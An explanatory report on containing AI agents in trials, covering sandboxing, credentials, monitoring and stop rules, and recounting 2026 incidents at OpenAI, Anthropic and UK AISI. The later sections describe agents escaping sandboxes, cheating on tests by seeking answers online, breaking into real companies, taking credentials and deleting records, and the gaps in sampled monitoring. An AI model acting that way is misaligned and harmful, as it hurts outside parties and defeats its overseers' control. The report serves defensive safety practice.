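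The agents also work for longer between stops. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They have shortened somewhat since, and the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

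That last result shows why rising autonomy isn't always a failure of control. If an agent gets better, its users have good reason to interrupt it less. But in the data, a user who has switched off the checks to save time looks much the same as one who has good grounds for trust. These figures also come from one company, and mostly from software work.

The developer can raise autonomy too. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Anthropic planned to extend this to large business customers after notifying their administrators. The change tightened control in one respect, because users' broadest permission rules don't apply in auto mode. But at a company that had relied on the old default, agents would ask for approval less often without anyone there having decided on it. Administrators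 can prevent this by fixing the mode centrally.

### Limits on who may use a model

The restrictions so far apply to every user, but a developer can also limit who gets the model at all. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

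OpenAI took a different view and opened its cybersecurity programme to more people from the start, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted in April. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued that confining models with strong cyber abilities to very few partners "misses the central challenge", since attackers will not wait and similar abilities will spread anyway. It proposed stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models, and the ability after launch to cut a user's quota, lower their access tier or remove them.

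The two companies' terms have since become much more alike. Anthropic has kept the split between public Fable and vetted-only Mythos models in version 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access for security work, and OpenAI has two approved tiers in a programme called Daybreak Trusted Access. These were the terms at the start of December 2026:

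| Tier | Who can apply | Purpose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as responding to attacks and analysing malware | Identity check; decision usually due in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | Up to 75 users; background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 users; in-depth review with the US government |
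| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models, but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Both programmes combine vetting with other restrictions. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an approved user turns them on, and bars customers from building Daybreak into products for others. Anthropic requires Defense users to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and will bar long-lived keys from 15 December. It normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse.

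Restricting access affects some users more than others. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. Most users would hardly notice the difference, but a security tester whose work resembles an attack may find the public model useless. Anthropic warns that even approved users will run into some blocks. Users can also lose access for political reasons. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a group of US organisations after the government lifted export controls.

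Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an intermediate option. Customers of the company's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan code they own, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. They can't give the model their own instructions, and a person has to approve every fix. This lets many more people benefit from a restricted model, as long as their work fits a task the developer has defined in advance.

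Vetting a user does little to stop a model from acting recklessly. A well-meaning security team with a Mythos model has an agent with fewer safeguards than the public version, and the team has to contain that agent itself. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still preparing guidance on containment for partners with access to Mythos 5.

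### AI laboratories' own staff

Employees of AI companies have the freest access to the most capable models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and agentic work. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and for internal use only.

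Much of this internal use gives agents high autonomy outside any trial. The agents work on live systems, so their mistakes take effect, and they may run on models that have had less testing than any model on sale. Internal use also has benefits, provided someone is watching the agents. The staff are unusually expert, the company can log what the agents do, and problems can emerge that tests have missed, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model and Mythos Preview.

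Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did things like upload an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or try to restructure a live database. Auto mode, the default when Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, has stopped more serious actions. In one long session, Anthropic says, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

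By April 2026, Anthropic's security team had concluded that internal use of agents had outgrown the company's usual access controls and monitoring. Anthropic then cut the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or the files that make up its models. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its most autonomous internal agents now run in a sandbox or under the automatic reviewer.

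Monitoring was less complete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) lists what Anthropic's monitors covered in after-the-fact reviews of internal activity. One monitor read all the extended reasoning output from commonly used agent programs, but only 5% of another class of output that showed signs of tool use. At that rate, a single harmful action has a 5% chance of being read. If an agent repeats the action ten times and the monitor samples each instance independently, it has about a 40% chance of reading at least one.

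Anthropic's argument that it would notice a seriously misbehaving model relies partly on these monitors. thezvi is sceptical, because the company only discovered that some of its test runs had live internet access when it went back through old records. The same risk report also disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Since then, Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Other organisations face the same problem whenever staff can start an agent outside the approved tools. Limits on the database, the network and the credentials still apply to such an agent, but restrictions built only into the approved tools do not.

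## Building and running an isolated trial

In everyday use, an organisation's main protection is that the agent can do little on its own. A trial deliberately removes that protection, so safety depends on the environment and on monitoring. Several trials reached real people and systems in the summer of 2026, and the organisations involved then published rules for running them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, covers the company's own research. On 31 August Anthropic published practices for outside evaluators and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Government agencies in Britain, the United States and Australia added guidance in the autumn.

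Most of these rules are for tests of hacking ability, in which the developer has switched off some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's practices don't apply to customers who use its safeguarded models. The invoice company can therefore use lighter versions of some measures, but it needs to follow the same steps.

### Deciding what the trial should answer

A trial needs a question, because the question determines which parts of the environment have to be realistic. The invoice company might ask how often the agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong supplier when nobody checks invoices under $500. Answering that requires realistic invoices, including messy ones, and a payment system that behaves like the bank's, but no internet connection. In the July test that went wrong, UK AISI was asking how much damage a model could do in an attacker's hands. According to its *Incident Report* (2026),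 this is why AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards.

The size of the trial also depends on the question. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). 300 correct payments in a row therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100, and it takes 3,000 to rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000. The company has 24,000 invoices from last year, which is enough for the larger trial. Before the agent starts, the company should write down the number of runs, the result that counts as a pass and the events that would end the trial, because people find it easy to excuse a failure they have already seen.

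The alternative is an open-ended trial, in which staff give the agent varied work and watch what it does. This can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate.

Somebody senior also has to accept the risk. UK AISI designed its sandboxing toolkit so that the technical leads and a senior person responsible for the evaluation can agree on protections case by case.

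### Choosing the isolation

The toolkit offers three ways to build a sandbox. Two use containers, which keep programs apart but share the core of the host machine's operating system. Docker Compose is easier to start with, and Kubernetes can simulate more complex environments. The third, Proxmox, uses virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and UK AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. Containers use fewer computing resources and start faster, so they suit thousands of low-risk runs. The invoice agent could probably run in one if the host machine holds nothing valuable.

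With all three, the AI model runs outside the sandbox. So does Inspect, UK AISI's testing program, which sends the model's commands in and so starts everything that happens inside. This makes Inspect worth protecting, and UK AISI is considering how to defend it against an agent that attacks it from inside the sandbox.

OpenAI now requires two kinds of isolation for its high-risk research. Workload isolation puts a strong sandbox around model-written code and any software that could be compromised while handling a model's output. Network isolation separates the work from the internet and from OpenAI's other internal networks. OpenAI designed the network controls so that one compromised part is not enough for an agent to escape. Its strictest requirements apply to cyber-related work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI decided in August might have a critical level of hacking ability.

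A second barrier adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If each barrier fails in one run out of 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If both rely on the same service, one fault there can open both. OpenAI has been removing shared services that might be vulnerable. Anthropic concluded after its own incidents that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

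Even strong isolation has limits. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company set its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models got out of hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between supposedly separate tasks. OpenAI found these weaknesses in a deliberate test, before an agent found them in a real run. But a company with weaker models and fewer engineers shouldn't assume that its own virtual machines would do better against an equally strong agent.

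Each run should also start in a fresh environment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible and limits on communication between agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.) If one agent can leave files or messages that the next one finds, the runs are no longer independent, and a problem in one can spread to others. Reusing an environment saves setup time but is reasonable only when the trial is about work that builds up over many sessions.

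A sandbox can also reveal too much to the agent inside it. In April, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The invoice company should replace real names and account numbers in its copied records with invented ones, always using the same replacement for a given name or number so that the agent can still match an invoice to its order.

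### How much of the outside world to let in

By default, Anthropic runs cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox that has no internet access and connects only to the model. This is the safest arrangement, but an agent that will use live websites and services in its job may behave differently without them. There are four main ways to give the agent websites and services to use during a trial.

| Option | What the agent can reach | What the trial can show | Main weakness |
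|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | Stand-ins for a bank, a mailbox or a website | What the agent does when its actions seem to take effect | Each stand-in behaves only as its builder expected |
| Recorded websites | Saved copies of real pages | How the agent searches and reads | Saved pages go out of date, and no live service responds |
| Narrow allowlist | A few real addresses | How the agent works with particular live services | The agent can misuse anything those services offer |
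| Open internet | Almost anything online | How the agent behaves with the access a person would have | Strangers may bear the cost of its mistakes |

Simulated services are the only option that lets an agent safely send payments or messages. They can be very simple. In experiments Anthropic reported in August, a second language model made up the result of every tool call, so the agent could attack simulated companies without touching a real system. But if a simulated bank approves every payment, the trial won't show how the agent handles rejected transfers or duplicate requests. The agent may also realize from a crude simulation that it is being tested, which could change how it behaves.

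Recorded websites make trials more realistic for agents that do research. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. Models still need to practise looking things up, operating websites and using software. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) explains that removing those tasks would disconnect training from the work the models do later. OpenAI therefore indexed and stored a large body of web content for the models to search and browse offline. This is expensive at OpenAI's scale, but a company with a narrower question might need to save only a few hundred pages.

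The US agencies recommend a strict allowlist (a list of permitted addresses, like the one in Cowork) where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. But a permitted site where an agent downloads software may also let it open accounts and post messages. If the agent only needs certain programs or files, staff can download them beforehand and put them in the sandbox.

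UK AISI argued for open access on the grounds of realism. Human attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do in their hands, and a developer might then release a dangerous model. This is a serious argument, and AISI says open access had been common practice in such evaluations. But agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), and the people they targeted had never agreed to take part. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

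It now requires staff to justify internet access. Anthropic decides with each evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its scope. Either way, the decision should lapse whenever a more capable model enters the trial.

The trade-off is often less severe than it looks, because a trial has to be realistic only in the respects that affect its question. For the invoice agent, the wording of invoices and the errors in supplier records matter a great deal. A live bank connection would add very little information, as long as the simulated bank accepts and rejects payments by the same rules as the real one. AISI says it enabled internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. Stocking tools inside the range would have met much of that need, although the agents would then have known which tools to use.

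Where live access matters, an organisation can do most runs in a sealed environment and a few with a narrow allowlist, while a person watches in real time. If the agent fails in 1% of 1,000 sealed runs and in none of 20 supervised ones, the supervised runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in seven, so they would reveal only a large difference between the two settings. More live runs would give a better estimate but expose more outsiders to the agent's mistakes.

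### Keeping credentials outside

An agent needs access to do its work, but it rarely needs to hold the password. Anthropic tells evaluators to keep the keys to its models outside the sandbox. A program outside the sandbox can add the key to each permitted request, so the agent gets the result without seeing the key. The invoice company can issue a password that works only on the simulated bank.

Sometimes a trial needs a real credential, for example to use a supplier's live test service. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises organisations to limit the credential's permissions, make it short-lived and be able to revoke it quickly. The company should test revocation before the trial, because a cancelled key may keep working for several minutes.

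### Checking the seal and the task

Anthropic wants evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed where it should be. One of its practices is to let the model being evaluated look for weaknesses first. The model analyses the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet access, and the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one. Evaluators should ideally test the sandbox this way at length, because some evaluations involve thousands of runs.

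Checking once at the start takes less time, but a later software update or changed setting can open an outside connection. If a wrong setting leaves one run in 1,000 connected, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 runs will be connected. An automatic check that blocks the agent from starting when it finds an outside connection adds a few seconds to each run. Testers can do the longer search for weaknesses before the trial and again after each change to the environment or the model.

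These checks find only openings that the tester thinks of or the model happens to discover, and they don't help when the opening is deliberate. In July, AISI published a case study on using advanced models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. In an incident that month, agents misused internet access that staff had given them, so AISI reported no attempt to break out of the sandbox.

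The task needs checking too. Anthropic tells evaluators to confirm that an agent can solve each challenge in principle, because an agent that can't solve it the intended way will often try another and may leave the permitted scope. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe mistakenly that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so making a task solvable reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

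Broken tasks seem to be common even at a company that looks for them. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and openings for cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

The best check that a task can be completed is for a person or a script to complete it by the intended route, in the same environment the agent will use. Some realistic tasks have no good solution, such as processing an invoice with no matching order. If the agent in a trial has nobody to ask, it can only guess or break a rule. The invoice company should let the agent mark such an invoice as unpaid, give a reason and move on, and should count that as a correct answer.

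### Writing the scope

An agent's instructions should specify its targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic asks evaluators to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

The difference matters when the claim is false. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, its models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this may have led a model to question whether the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not the connection was open. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. A trial can avoid this by using invented names and checking that nobody owns them.

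The invoice company might write: "Pay only suppliers on the attached list, using the test account. Do not contact suppliers or access the internet. If you cannot pay an invoice under these rules, record why and move on to the next." A weaker version would tell the agent that it is in a simulation where nothing it does can cause harm. If the isolation failed, the agent would then be more likely to treat a real supplier as a fake one.

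The agents' instructions need to cover which actions are allowed as well as which systems. According to OpenAI, the prompt in AISI's test named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents not to use the open internet in their attack or not to deceive people. It had not been clear with earlier models that such instructions were necessary.

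If a trial is meant to test whether the agent respects unstated limits, as a sensible employee would, a detailed list of prohibitions would hide the answer. The organisation can then leave some limits out of the prompt, as long as the sandbox prevents the agent from crossing them with real effect. Written limits are never a substitute for a barrier. The Australian guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI now says that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.

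### Watching the run and stopping it

A monitor should follow what the agent does, what it sends over the network and, where available, its written reasoning. Anthropic tells evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise as well. For instance, if the agent was supposed to use a fixed list of suppliers, paying a new one is a violation. Otherwise it isn't.

The alternative is to read the logs afterwards, which takes fewer resources and may be enough for a sealed sandbox with nothing valuable inside. It was not enough for AISI, where agents began acting out of scope on 25 July and general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but a monitor designed to watch the evaluation might have caught the activity days earlier.

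Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

| Rule or case | What triggers a response | What happens | How fast |
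|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August rules | Monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical boundary | Staff investigate, and pause the run if they can't clear it | 30 minutes to alert, then 30 to decide |
| Anthropic, August measures | A model aggressively probes or tries to escape its environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access | A program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Before the action runs |
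| AISI, July incident | General security monitoring finds unusual data transfers | Staff end all runs and isolate the machines | Within an hour of the alert, but about three days after the activity began |
| OpenAI, November rules | A monitor detects that a model has reached the internet | The work stops automatically | No time given |

OpenAI's August targets allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. An agent taking 200 actions an hour could take 200 more before being paused, which may be tolerable in a sealed sandbox but is far too many on a live network. The pause also depends on staff. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as an immediate halt, but OpenAI wrote that the teams "are expected to pause the activity".

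OpenAI has since added faster measures. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for sandboxed research, internal use and public release. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model taking 200 actions an hour could take about two more in that time.

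OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which makes sense when an incident would cost far more than a pause. If a pause wastes $2,000 of computing time and an unstopped incident costs $100,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 2%. The 30-minute limit prevents people from debating an uncertain alert at length while the agent keeps running.

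#### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. If running the agents costs $50,000, monitoring adds about $10,000, or a sixth of the total. eWeek's comparison to devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring overstates the overhead, because the 20% applies only to the activity that OpenAI monitors.

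False alarms also take up staff time. Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions in Claude Code. At that rate, ten agents working around the clock at 200 actions an hour each would produce 192 false alarms a day from 48,000 actions. Staff who spend 15 minutes on each alarm would need 48 hours to review them. OpenAI reduces this work by screening in stages. Inexpensive detectors run all the time and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, so people see only the cases that remain.

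AI systems therefore do most of the monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the US guidance cautions against relying on AI alone, and that experts favour combining AI monitors with technical controls and human oversight. People can spend their limited time reviewing the remaining alerts, checking a random selection of unflagged runs and testing the monitor. The invoice company could plant a forbidden payment in the trial and time how long somebody takes to stop the agent.

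Monitoring also has to cover the right runs. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) of models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says the main gap in its security work had been outside evaluations.

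#### Who can stop and restart a trial

The Australian guidance tells organisations to ensure operators can isolate systems or stop testing when necessary, and to test the shutdown procedure. Johnson reports that the US agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. The two recommendations are compatible if anyone on duty can stop a run without permission but only a senior person can restart it. Requiring an employee to reach an executive first may delay an urgent stop.

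### Reviewing, reporting and cleaning up

Reviewers have to read transcripts as well as results, because a high success rate may include tasks that the agent completed in forbidden ways. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has released two free tools for reviewing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. After its incident, it combined automated scanning of all the runs with expert reading.

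Reading only a sample saves time but easily misses rare events. If AISI had read a random 12 of its 122 transcripts, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten runs with unsanctioned actions. The same hours are usually better spent scanning every transcript automatically and having people read the flagged runs, plus a few others.

The results should include runs that the monitor stopped. Suppose the monitor stops 8 of 100 runs and the agent completes 90 of the remaining 92 correctly. Leaving out the stopped runs gives a success rate of 98%, but the agent finished only 90% of its tasks correctly and within the rules.

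The US agencies' definitions help an organisation decide what to report. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider is affected. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If an agent misbehaves because an attacker secretly gave it instructions, the agencies do not treat that as primarily a control incident, but an organisation should still record it because it exposes a real weakness.

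Organisations should also set up a way for outsiders to report problems. When an incident affects others, the agencies recommend coordinating with them, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. AISI told the code-hosting site GitHub what AISI's agents had done, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

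Cleaning up is much easier with a list of every account, file and message that the agent created. The organisation should keep this list outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter it. It should also copy the evidence, and can then revoke any credentials and delete the environment.

After an incident, the organisation should fix and recheck the containment before resuming, which can take weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the end of September. By then it had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed its evaluations,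 with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute describes these changes as a first phase. A monitor that adds 20% to a trial's computing costs seems fairly cheap compared with two months of interrupted testing.

### A checklist for judging a trial

Most of these practices are still voluntary, so an outsider can't rely on a certificate to judge a trial. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says that it does not seek to impose requirements but hopes its work will inform later technical standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards a full safety case, meaning a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, as an aspiration for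 now.

The US agencies recommend independent auditors, but people disagree about who should do the work. Johnson describes critics who think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known research groups, including METR, and should use established security firms. A security firm may be better at judging the barriers, and a group that studies AI behaviour at judging whether the task and instructions pushed the agent to misbehave.

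Whoever reviews a trial should ask for records made at the time. An internet connection that nobody can justify, or a run that nobody on duty could stop, is reason enough to reject a trial even if everything else is in order.

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What was the trial meant to find out? | A dated plan with the number of runs, the pass mark and the events that end the trial | A plan that somebody wrote after seeing the results |
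| Who accepted the risk? | A named senior person, with a record of what they knew | Approval carried over from a weaker model |
| What could the agent reach? | A list of every connection, with a reason for each | "No internet access", with no test to support it |
| What if one barrier failed? | A second barrier that doesn't depend on the first, and results from attempts to break both | Protection that rests on one setting |
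| Did the agent hold real credentials? | None, or a few short-lived ones that staff have practised revoking | Permanent or shared keys inside the sandbox |
| Did anyone check the seal? | A logged check for each run | One check during setup |
| Could the agent succeed within the rules? | A completed solution by the intended route, in the same environment | A task that nobody has ever solved |
| What instructions did the agent get? | The full prompt, with targets, actions and network limits | False claims about the environment, or targets with real companies' names |
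| Who was watching? | The share of runs monitored, and the response time to a planted breach | A monitor that nobody has tested |
| Who could stop the run? | Records of drills in which staff on duty stopped it themselves | A rule that staff need permission first |
| What did the reviewers read? | Scans of all transcripts, human reading of some, and results that include stopped runs | Final scores only |
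| What went wrong? | A log of incidents and near-misses, notices to those affected and a clean-up list | Thousands of runs without a single near-miss on record |

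## How trials in 2026 reached real people and systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in their trials had acted on real people's systems. Most of these trials tested hacking ability, so the agents were instructed to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. The agents got out of the trials by different routes, and the time it took anyone to notice also varied.

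### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to attack a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a shared internal service that did have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to Sol itself.

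The agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service that let them reach the internet and exchange messages across tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers online, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account belonging to a customer of another service. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

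The technical report also shows how many chances OpenAI had to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | A team notices some of the activity around this time, but the leaders of incident response don't learn what it means |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
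| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service | Staff take it offline and make repairs; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the intruder affected its data |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alert follows | Staff stop the test and connect it to Hugging Face |
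| 21 July | – | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert. Staff had correctly identified its source but let the run continue. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Stopping the run in June, and keeping it stopped until someone understood the activity, would have helped much more, because it would have ended the test two weeks before the break-in.

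The tasks themselves contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Difficulty alone may not explain the whole gap, because agents also worked longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that more reasoning raised the chance of joining in. Some agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring required more. Continuing the attack gained them no points.

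OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A company running many experiments may therefore take over a week to find everything it meant to stop, even after a serious incident.

### Claude models and a connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations.

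The trials were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a fictional company's computers to retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a security testing company that works with several AI developers, built the environments. The open connection contradicted Anthropic's prompt to Claude. It resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked well enough to discover it.

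The effects varied:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour. The model then entered a security company's systems.
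- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. The two that it could reach had noticed nothing.

The first search also missed a fourth break-in. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set of runs the search had left out. The break-in happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

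Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor measure of how often Claude attacks a real system when it can. The total includes every run that might have had internet access, and probably many in which Claude never had a reason to use it. Each of the six runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had time to intervene.

On 4 August, OpenAI reported a similar accident in Irregular's environment. A model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said Meta had also reported something similar, though that is much weaker evidence than a published investigation.

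The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the evaluation supply chain, not in four separate model failures. One supplier's mistake did affect more than one developer, which buyers of testing services should take seriously. But a faulty connection doesn't explain everything the models did with it. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation it withdrew part of that judgement and now attributes them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

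### UK AISI's deliberate internet access

UK AISI deliberately allowed open internet access in its trial. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, one established and one new, by having seven models try to break into them and retrieve a hidden item. It ran the challenge 122 times, with the reduced safeguards described earlier.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These are small numbers from a single task, so they don't establish a general ranking of the two models.

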